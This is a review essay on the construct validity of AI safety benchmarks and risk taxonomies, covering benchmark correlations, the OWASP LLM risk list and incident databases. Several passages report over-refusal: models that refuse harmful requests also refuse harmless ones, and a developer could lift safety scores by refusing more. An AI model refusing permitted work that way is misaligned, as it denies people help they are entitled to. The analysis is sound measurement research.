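Different tests of whether AI models will help with fraud or malware rank the models in much the same order, but tests of privacy, hate and political campaigning often rank them differently. Even when tests of the same harm agree, they may agree no more closely than tests of different harms, because models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse others too.

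A safety test, which developers call a benchmark, has a fixed set of prompts and a method for scoring a model's answers. Many benchmarks give a separate score for each category of harm. Comparing a category's scores across benchmarks can help check its construct validity without asking anyone to label incidents. If "privacy" names one thing, two sound tests of privacy should give similar results.

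### The multitrait-multimethod test

Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits, each with several methods, and comparing all the correlations. It argued that every score reflects both the trait and the method. In one study it re-examined, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably measured classmates' general opinion of a child.

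For AI safety, the traits are categories of harm and the methods are benchmarks. Suppose benchmarks A and B each score the same models on fraud and privacy. This table shows invented rank correlations between the four scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

| | A: fraud | A: privacy | B: fraud |
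|---|---|---|---|
| A: privacy | 0.60 | | |
| B: fraud | 0.80 | 0.40 | |
| B: privacy | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The two fraud scores correlate at 0.80, which is evidence of convergent validity. For discriminant validity, this correlation should also be higher than the correlations between fraud and privacy scores. It is, whether those scores come from different benchmarks (0.35 and 0.40) or the same benchmark (0.60 and 0.65).

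The two privacy tests agree only weakly, with a correlation of 0.30. A's fraud scores predict how models rank on B's privacy test slightly better than A's privacy scores do.

Comparing with other harms in the same benchmark is the stricter check, because those scores share a scoring method and a style of prompt. Campbell and Fiske thought that most psychological measures would fail it, so a narrow failure is only weak evidence against a category. Failing the comparison with a different harm in a different benchmark is much stronger evidence. Campbell and Fiske's example of this kind of failure is a set of "social intelligence" tests from the 1930s. Three of these tests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with each other, but between 0.29 and 0.40 with tests of ordinary mental ability that used different methods. On that evidence, nobody had shown that social intelligence was a separate ability.

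*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the test. Ordinary correlations mix real differences with measurement error, and the original guidelines gave no way to tell whether a gap between two correlations could be due to chance. Both problems are serious when a study covers only a few AI models.

### Ten categories in five benchmarks

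*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) applied the stricter check to five benchmarks and 13 open models. All five take their categories from AI companies' usage policies, which gives some reason to expect "privacy" to mean much the same in each.

They also had each model answer every prompt once, then scored the same answers with all five methods. For prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of answers unsafe, while the other four rated between 12% and 45% unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas the JailbreakBench scorer, which requires the most evidence of the other four, looks for specific harmful details. This difference in how much evidence of harm the scorers require is a problem with the tests and doesn't show where one category ends and another begins.

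For each category of harm, the table shows how closely model rankings matched across benchmarks, and how closely they matched the rankings for other harms within the same benchmark.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
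| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The top four categories pass by at most 0.03, and the next three fail by equally small margins. These margins are too small to mean much, because with 13 models, the usual approximation gives a correlation of 0.80 a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.94. Averaging over several pairs of benchmarks reduces this uncertainty only a little, since every pair ranks the same 13 models. It is safer to treat the top seven categories as tied and the bottom three as clear failures.

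Correlations between safety scores can be misleading when only a few models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents and at first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

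Measurement error probably can't explain why privacy tests agree so little. If the privacy scores were very noisy, perhaps because the benchmarks had few privacy prompts, they would also correlate less with scores for other harms in the same benchmark. They do, but not by much (0.685, compared with 0.813 for fraud). If noise caused that whole difference, the same amount of noise would reduce agreement between privacy tests only to about 0.60, but the actual figure is 0.29.

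Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this analysis exploratory. They matched categories by their labels, so prompts in a matched category may be about different things, and some of the failures could be cases of the jingle fallacy. The hate category also includes harassment and violence, so two benchmarks could have quite different prompts in it. GuardZoo's merged label could similarly hide a difference between hate speech and discrimination.

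### What disagreement about privacy could mean

The privacy tests may disagree because the benchmarks define "privacy" in different but equally sound ways. Among the prompts that divided the scorers most, Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe some that ask how the user could get someone's personal details by phone. Others ask how a person might react if someone collected their travel history without consent. The first kind of request could help a snoop, while the second is closer to asking for a victim's point of view. A model could refuse one kind and answer the other, so two benchmarks that concentrated on different kinds could rank models differently without either being wrong. The disagreement would then reflect a problem with the taxonomy, whose label would be too vague for test designers to know what to include.

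Faulty scoring could produce the same low correlation even if everyone agreed on what privacy meant. Some scorers penalise a model for explaining how surveillance cameras reveal private information, while others penalise only step-by-step help. A scorer with a broad rule about "ethical concerns" may even penalise a model that refuses and then explains why. A clearer scoring rule might fix this, but redefining the category wouldn't.

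Privacy may also be a poor category for describing how models behave. How well a model protects medical records may not predict how well it protects home addresses, even if privacy is well defined and the answers are well scored. In that case, scores on different privacy prompts should correlate weakly even within a single benchmark.

Researchers could narrow down the cause by having one scorer judge the privacy answers from every benchmark. If the rankings then agreed, differences in scoring probably caused the original disagreement. If they still disagreed, researchers could sort the prompts by type of request and check whether agreement improved within each group. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's crossed design could supply the answers for these tests, but the category results they report are averages over pairs of benchmarks, which don't separate the effect of prompts from that of scoring.

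Prompts can differ a great deal between datasets. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the prompts in five safety datasets and found that one concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. Typical prompts were 55 to 136 characters long in three of the datasets and more than 700 in the other two. The comparison covered only prompts, so it can't show whether these differences change how models rank.

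Low correlation between tests in the same category isn't always a fault. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate for the total to be useful. Similarly, "privacy" could be a useful heading for a company's legal team even if it covered several unrelated behaviours. But it would be a mistake to test only one of those behaviours and report the result as "privacy".

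### Bias tests that track reasoning

Desai and colleagues made a much broader comparison, of 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They dropped eight benchmarks, either because the better models scored almost the same or because formatting mistakes distorted the ranking. They grouped the rest by what each is supposed to measure. Some groups covered capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and others safety, such as bias, privacy and refusal.

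Safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than the average within capability groups. Correlations for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe text were frequently close to zero or negative.

Only some of this is evidence about risk categories. Refusal, for example, is a model behavior rather than a kind of harm. Desai and colleagues also created some of the groups themselves. Their "unsafe behavior" group includes a test of knowledge useful for building weapons and a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Few taxonomies would group those two tests together, so disagreement between the tests wouldn't count against any taxonomy in use.

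Bias is a better example, because most of the taxonomies include it and several benchmarks measure it separately for gender and race. If "gender bias" is a consistent trait, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree. But gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed far more than scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks, with a difference of 0.72 between the average correlations. The schoolchildren's ratings showed the same pattern, with the method mattering more than the trait.

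Benchmarks measure different things under the name of bias. BBQ includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. DecodingTrust-Fair has a model predict whether people earn more than $50,000 from details such as their age, education, race and gender, and then compares the predictions across groups. A model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other, so a company that read only the word "bias" in a safety report wouldn't know which problem it had avoided.

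Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This may be because either bias or bad reasoning could lead a model to answer "John" to the gym question. Similarly, DecodingTrust-Fair correlated more strongly with general knowledge than with bias, by 0.14, perhaps because a model with more information about real inequality predicts larger income gaps.

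These results are evidence against the tests, not against bias as a category. They matter because OpenAI and Anthropic used BBQ accuracy as the only bias benchmark in their GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 releases, respectively. A better score could mean that a model was less biased or only that it was better at noticing missing information. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability. If more capable models really are less biased, BBQ accuracy would correlate with reasoning even if it were a good test of bias.

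Their claim that the scoring format matters more than the concept is less convincing. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they found that whether a language model judged the answers was a better predictor of which tests agreed than the concept being tested. But a language model judged all but one of the refusal tests and none of the others, so format and concept were almost the same thing in this comparison. The one multiple-choice refusal test behaved more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, which supports their claim, but it is a single benchmark.

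### When agreement only measures refusal

High agreement between tests can be misleading too. A model that refuses any request that mentions a crime would score well on fraud, malware and hate in every benchmark, even if it couldn't tell a request to write a scam from a request for advice on avoiding one.

Something like this may explain the top of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's table. Fraud rankings from different benchmarks correlate at 0.842, but rankings for fraud and other harms within the same benchmark correlate almost as strongly. The choice of models probably also raises these correlations. Three of the 13 models had been modified to stop them refusing, and two of those ranked near the unsafe end whatever the prompts or scorer. A few models like that can raise the correlation between almost any two categories.

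*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for such general tendencies in eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory treats each model like a student sitting an exam. It estimates the model's ability from the questions it passes, taking into account how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Across the 134 models with complete results, one underlying factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities across the benchmarks, and three factors together explained 77%.

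| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Other automatic scorers |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Searching for set phrases |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, and its scores had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with those two. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often too. Desai and colleagues found the same conflict in their larger collection, with an average correlation of −0.42. A developer could raise a model's average safety score just by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

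The three factors don't correspond to three kinds of harm, since Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, is in the same group as a test of truthfulness. The groups also match the scoring methods exactly, as the table shows, so differences in scoring may partly explain the grouping. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their names for the factors only summarise the pattern, and that they can't settle whether there are two factors or three. Their main analysis gives each benchmark one overall score, so it can't show whether results for fraud and malware, for example, differ within a benchmark. The study is good evidence that some safety tests are redundant and that averaging them is risky, but it doesn't justify reducing a risk taxonomy to three categories.

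### Looking inside one benchmark

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked within a benchmark to see whether a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which they call "harmful refusal", is a single trait. They used data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University. Three of its four relevant datasets were too easy, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%, so they studied the fourth, HarmBench, using results from 81 models on 398 requests.

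If refusing harmful requests is one trait, a single score for each model should be enough to predict which requests that model refuses. Stewart and colleagues compared a single score with three scores, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They also tried seven scores, one for each HarmBench harm category, such as cybercrime or misinformation. They held back a fifth of the results to test the predictions and measured the error with log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

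| Scores for each model | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One overall score (best version) | 0.322 |
| Three, by type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven, by category of harm | 0.255 |

A single score was clearly not enough to predict refusals, but the seven categories of harm predicted them hardly any better than the three types of request. The way someone phrases a request may therefore matter about as much as the harm involved. Two benchmarks could disagree about cybercrime because one uses blunt requests and the other uses long stories.

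Copyright stood out most. Its scores correlated only 0.45 with scores for direct requests and 0.60 with scores for scenario requests, while those two correlated 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, while refusing to help with a weapon depends on whether it recognises the request as harmful. This is one of the few results here that support a particular boundary in a taxonomy, because the lower correlations have a plausible explanation.

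Even without the copyright requests, separate scores for direct and scenario requests predicted better than one score (0.278 against 0.293), so copyright wasn't the whole explanation. That follow-up didn't test the other six categories of harm, so it is unclear how much they would separate without copyright. In the full analysis, most of their correlations with each other were between about 0.65 and 0.85. The 81 models also came from a limited number of developers, and models from one developer often share training methods, so they provide less independent evidence than 81 unrelated models would.

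The audit also found that a single score can create misleading differences between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall scores differed clearly by company on 13 requests. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on each type of request, only one difference remained. They caution that this matching could also hide real differences.

### Should categories that always move together be merged?

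If every model that helps with fraud also helped with malware, a company could save money by testing for only one of these harms until it changed how it trained its models. But it would still need both categories when choosing safeguards. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer, but that wouldn't stop malware from spreading through a hospital.

Correlations between benchmark scores also depend on how developers train their models. If companies teach models to refuse fraud and malware together, the two scores will rise and fall together. If some companies then concentrated on malware, the correlation could drop sharply, even though neither harm would have changed. Benchmark correlations describe how current models behave, so they can show that two scores are redundant today but not that the harms are the same.

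Agreement is more informative when the tests use very different methods. Campbell and Fiske treated agreement between similar methods as closer to reliability, and agreement between different methods as evidence of validity. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, but both give models harmful requests and use a language model to judge the replies, so this is weaker evidence of validity than the same correlation between very different tests would be.

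Wang and colleagues compared less similar tests. AgentHarm gives an AI agent harmful multi-step tasks, while R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of other agents' actions are unsafe. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, yet it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. Both results could be accurate, because the AgentHarm score measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, regardless of whether it refused, so an agent can look safe because it is incompetent.

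AgentHarm did agree with a test of whether chatbots resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' general knowledge, the correlation between their scores on the two tests was 0.72. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 19 models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. The tests pose very different tasks, but both measure whether a model helps with something harmful, so their agreement is better evidence of a shared trait than agreement between two similar lists of prompts would be.

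## Do expert risk lists match the record of incidents?

Expert lists match the record of incidents poorly, but this is weak evidence that the experts are wrong. The number of incidents recorded for a risk depends partly on how dangerous it is, but also on how people define its category, how many people use the AI systems involved, and what journalists and security researchers report.

### OWASP's test of its own list

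Until 2026, OWASP ranked its Top 10 for LLM applications using only practitioners' judgment. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by Kyriakos Lambros and Steve Wilson, who lead the list, compares an expert vote with public records. About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate categories for importance. Ten of the categories came from the 2025 list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that OWASP merged into broader ones.

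Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records and could label 6,639 of them. All but 342 came from databases of software vulnerabilities, and the rest came from the AIAAIC Repository of AI harms and controversies. Many of these "incidents" may have involved no harm, because a vulnerability record describes a flaw that somebody may have fixed before it hurt anyone. Lambros and Wilson used language models to sort the records into the 20 categories. They then used a statistical model to estimate how common each risk was, allowing for labelling errors, and to rank the categories.

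Weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. That range includes both chance-level agreement and what Landis and Koch call moderate agreement, so we can't tell from this comparison how well the experts did. Only 17 categories had enough data to include. The table shows the five largest mismatches, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Category | Rank in the vote | Rank by incidents |
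|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponized LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Memory poisoning means planting false or malicious material in the memory an AI agent keeps between sessions. Tool interface exploitation means attacking the connections through which a model uses other software.

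### One deepfake, three categories

Part of the gap arises because the categories overlap. A political deepfake could count as misinformation because it misleads, as weaponized abuse because somebody made it to do harm, or as cross-modal bypass because it is a video and that category covers attacks through images, video or sound. Lambros and Wilson concede that neither people nor models can reliably choose between the three. The category that the labelling models tend to assign in such cases gains incidents that could have been counted under the other two.

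The experts may also have been ranking a different risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the 2026 list still uses "misinformation" only for a model's own errors, which would exclude deepfakes such as the election clip. If the voters followed that definition, the 13th and 2nd places belong to different risks with the same name, another case of the jingle fallacy.

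Lambros and Wilson attribute misinformation's high incident rank largely to deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. A fake video of a politician is no evidence about how often a coding assistant's mistakes damage a company's software. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the published list as warning that when a model's output drives a decision or another program, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" more often than voters assumed. That may well be true, but misinformation's incident rank is weak evidence for it.

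They attribute the 863 incidents of weaponized abuse to a broad definition that includes disinformation and deepfakes. But the AIAAIC Repository supplied only 342 records in total, so at least 521 of these incidents must have come from vulnerability databases, which mostly contain technical notices about software flaws. Either those databases contain far more deepfakes than one would expect, or the models put hundreds of ordinary flaws in the wrong category.

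Boundaries between categories may also lower the count for prompt injection. An attacker can use an injection to make a model reveal confidential data, and a coder could then file the incident under "sensitive information disclosure". That would confuse cause with consequence, the same mistake that produced many of the wrong labels in the National Vulnerability Database. Lambros and Wilson also found that their models had difficulty distinguishing injection from the exposure of hidden instructions, because attackers often expose the instructions to write a better injection.

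### Correcting for wrong labels

The statistical model corrects for two kinds of error. Precision is the share of records filed under a category that belong there, and recall is the share of records belonging there that the classifier finds. In its simplest form, the correction is:

estimated true count = labelled count × precision / recall

Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection and supply-chain risks to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that models search for relevant text. If the models put 100 records in that last category, only about 13 would belong there. If the models also found only half of the real cases, the true number would be about 26.

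The correction therefore lowers an estimate when precision is low and raises it when recall is low. One passage in the paper mistakenly describes "large upward corrections" for categories with low precision. A later passage describes the correction properly, so the error is probably in the explanation rather than in the model.

For 16 of the 20 categories, Lambros and Wilson had no direct measurement of recall among the AIAAIC records, so they assumed it was about 1%. They call this assumption conservative, but correcting for it under the simple formula multiplies a count by 100. They hadn't measured precision for these records either, and used a starting assumption that averages 50%. One news report of a harm could then represent about 50 real cases, while a vulnerability record with 90% precision and 50% recall would represent fewer than two. The full model is more complicated and gives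 such estimates wide ranges, but a ranking that mixes the two kinds of record still depends heavily on unmeasured values.

### Is the expert ranking "robust"?

Lambros and Wilson conclude that the expert ranking is robust because four other language models and a check against human labels did not change it. But those tests only checked whether a different classifier would change the order of categories in the incident ranking. The calculation did not use the experts' votes, so the results would have been the same however the experts had voted.

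The tests do offer some support for the incident ranking. The existing classifier scored 0.86 for balanced accuracy (the average share of each category's records that it labels correctly), while the four models scored 0.69 to 0.74. The classifier's ranking of categories also had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from 1,200 records that a person had checked.

The reviewer was one of the two authors, however, and nobody else labelled the same records. The reviewer first chose a label without seeing the models' votes, and disagreed with the models' consensus about 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer still rejected the consensus for 553 records, or 46%, so they must have switched to the models' answer for roughly 350. Some of those changes were probably corrections, but they make the human labels less independent of the models they are meant to test.

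Lambros and Wilson also leave it unclear which classifier produced the ranking. In one place they say that three language models voted on every record and set 2,394 aside as outside all 20 categories. Elsewhere they say the classifier behind the ranking never sets a record aside, although about 38% of the human-checked records belong in no category. The three voting models are also among the four that failed to beat this classifier. All four date from 2024 or 2025, so the test can't show how a newer model would perform.

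The paper also classified a separate set of 46 incidents involving AI agents, and reproduced only 26% of the existing labels. It calls this modest corroboration, but the result could equally mean that the labels don't transfer well to incidents that other people have collected.

### How the vote and the data became one list

The final ranking gives the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data shouldn't override practitioners' judgment. Giving the incident data a low weight is reasonable, given its problems.

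The result depends largely on the weights, though. The real method blends scores, but averaging the ranks gives a rough idea. Prompt injection gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, and misinformation gets 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25. With equal weights they would nearly tie, at 6.5 and 7.5. The published list puts prompt injection first and misinformation seventh.

Lambros and Wilson could not estimate recall for three of the ten published categories (data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, and weaknesses in vector databases), so they positioned these using the vote alone, without the incident data. They also did not rank the bottom four categories against each other, because their results did not separate them, though the published list gives each its own position.

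OWASP's choice of categories arguably mattered more than the weights. OWASP left all six new candidates off the published list, including memory poisoning and tool interface exploitation, which the experts had ranked fourth and seventh. Its separate list for AI agents may suit them better. Leaving out the six candidates also raised misinformation's rank. Twelve categories had ranked above it in the vote, but the published list has only nine others, so it would have made the top ten even without the incident data.

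### What developers and researchers mention

*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, makes a broader comparison using three sources. Developers' warnings come from model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Researchers' views come from an earlier version of the MIT repository, with 967 risks, and real harms come from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The team sorted the entries from all three sources into the seven MIT domains. The table shows the share of each source that fell in each of five domains.

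| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly mentioned the other two domains, discrimination and toxicity (44%, compared with 27% of incidents) and system failures (37%, compared with 24%). Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have blind spots for misuse and misinformation.

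The evidence is fairly good for developers and misuse, where the gap is 18 percentage points. But of the model cards with a section on risk, 96% had one that exactly duplicated another card's. Rao and colleagues counted these repeats, so the developers' column partly measures which warnings people copied most. Only 9,668 of about 461,000 cards contained any specific risks, and someone who publishes a small translation model may have thought about fraud and seen no reason to mention it.

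For researchers, the gap on misuse is only five points, and the labelling could explain part of it. People labelled the repository's risks, while a language model labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested that model on the repository, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. Its most common error was choosing misuse, which it did for 32 risks that people had put in other domains, about 3% of the repository. The same error could have raised the share of incidents labelled as misuse by a few points, unless the model missed as much misuse as it added. Rao and colleagues point out that many of the 32 risks fit both domains, which makes the comparison depend more on where the boundaries between domains are drawn.

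Shares also have to add up to 100%, so researchers who write at length about unemployment and pollution will devote a smaller share of their writing to fraud, even if they write about fraud as much as anyone.

Companies' legal disclosures are another kind of expert list. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,901 incidents against the filings of the companies involved, using the MIT subdomains. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. In one case of harm to society, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

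The size of this gap also depends on the categories used. When Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents by the seven MIT domains instead of the subdomains, the share that companies had never disclosed fell from 50% to 42%. It fell to 26% when they counted a mention of any AI harm. The difference between types of harm is more informative than these totals. Much of that difference is due to the law, since a harm to society can occur without costing the company anything.

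### What a count of incidents measures

Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count of incidents depends on how much people use AI systems, how often each use causes harm, and how often people report that harm. The count for a risk can therefore rise even as the technology gets safer.

Their example is conversations in which people in the United States tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that the number in which the chatbot responded badly grew about 1.7 times, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to 33%. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold over the same period, from 2 to 12, so someone who looked only at the database would overestimate how much harm had grown and miss the fall in the rate.

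These estimates are rough. The totals are probably too high, because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and OpenAI's figures for bad responses came from especially challenging conversations. They give only a 59% probability that use grew while harm per use fell. Still, the example shows how poorly a count can track what it is meant to measure.

Before an incident enters a database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the incident has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Small differences at each of these six steps compound. If a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each step, 53% of cases will enter the database. If a subtle harm has a 50% chance at each step, fewer than 2% will. The dramatic harm would appear 34 times as common even if the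 two were equally frequent.

Incident databases are especially likely to miss harms that build up slowly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that two major databases leave these harms out because they define an incident as a single event. Jiao and colleagues give an example from their study of children, emotional dependence on chatbots. People may also hide some uses of AI, such as unapproved use at work. Reporting bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but that journalists lose interest in individual failures as the technology becomes routine.

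Counting news articles instead of incidents doesn't solve this. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a single prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on an incident in the AI Incident Database. One contributor said they stopped when new articles became repetitive or they ran out of time.

Different collections can also give very different results for the same category. In *RiskNet*, 18% of incidents fall under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. In Rao and colleagues' analysis of the AI Incident Database, fraud and disinformation account for almost all of the misuse, and cyberattacks and weapons for very little. An expert ranking that put cyberattacks near the top would therefore match the first collection much better than the second. The collections cover different periods and had different labellers, so the gap doesn't show which is closer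 to the truth.

### Defended risks and new risks

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to block them, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, and if it is right, it would be a mistake to weaken the defences because the count is low. But a low count could also mean that experts overrated the risk. Telling the two explanations apart would require other evidence, such as the number of attacks that defences blocked, or the success rate against similar systems with weaker defences.

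New and rare risks pose a different problem, because there may be no incidents to record yet. A disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year has an 82% chance of not happening in ten years, so a decade without one would be little evidence that it is impossible.

Expert forecasts therefore need not match counts of past incidents. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the 24 MIT subdomains by the harm they might cause over the next five years. The five with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Of these, only false information and the weapons and cyberattacks subdomain are among the six most common subdomains in *RiskNet*.

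"Competitive dynamics" is the risk that developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems as a result. However serious this risk is, it may never appear often in an incident database, because when one of those systems fails, a coder will probably record the failure and not the race, as commentators first did with the Uber crash.

The experts' views on new threats will be easier to test later. If memory poisoning deserves its fourth place in OWASP's vote, reports of it should become more common as companies deploy more agents that remember past sessions. But wider use and closer inspection alone could also increase reports, so companies would need to record how many such agents they run and how often they check the agents' memories.

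## Does splitting a category change how people judge and fund risks?

In experiments on other subjects, people usually give a possibility more probability, and more money, when a list divides it into several entries. The size of the effect varies a lot between tasks, and nobody appears to have tested it on AI risks.

### What people miss when a list leaves things out

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

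Other groups saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The missing causes belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have risen sharply. The table compares these groups' estimates with what they should have been, based on the estimates of the group that saw the full tree.

| Branches removed | Correct share for "all other problems" | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|
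| None | | 8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 61% | 23% |

When the tree left out some branches, people moved only a small part of the missing branches' probability to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. Telling people to think about what the tree had left out only partly corrected it.

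When the researchers presented one branch as two separate ones, people thought it more important. Adding detail within the branches had only small effects. So the number of subcategories a risk has may matter less than whether they appear as separate entries in the list people are judging.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some "support", which is how strong the evidence for it seems, and people compare the support for the alternatives:

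judged probability of A rather than B = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Describing A in more detail, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, can bring forgotten possibilities to mind or make remembered ones more vivid. This increases the support for A and so raises its judged probability. Unpacking B lowers A's judged probability.

In one of their studies, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. They gave natural causes 58%. But when students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, such as accidents and homicide, the total rose from 32% to 53%. The increases were smaller when students estimated the percentage of all deaths due to each cause, instead of the probability for a single death.

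About 92% of deaths were actually from natural causes, so unpacking improved the estimate for natural causes and worsened the estimate for unnatural ones. A more detailed list can lead people to correct an underestimate or to exaggerate a risk they already overestimate, and we can't tell which from the change in their answers.

### The pull towards an even split

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen give a different explanation. They suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability, then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. Their answers therefore depend on how many possibilities the list contains, which is known as partition dependence. For example, people would start at 25% for each possibility in a list of four, but at 10% in a list of ten.

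Fox and Clemen found this pattern across five studies. They considered three other explanations for the fault-tree results: naming a cause makes it easier to think of, people interpret vague categories differently, and people assume that the researchers listed whatever matters most. They concluded that these explanations couldn't fully account for their findings.

The number of possibilities a question suggests can change people's estimates, even when the question doesn't list them. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The questions mean the same thing, but people gave higher estimates for the first.

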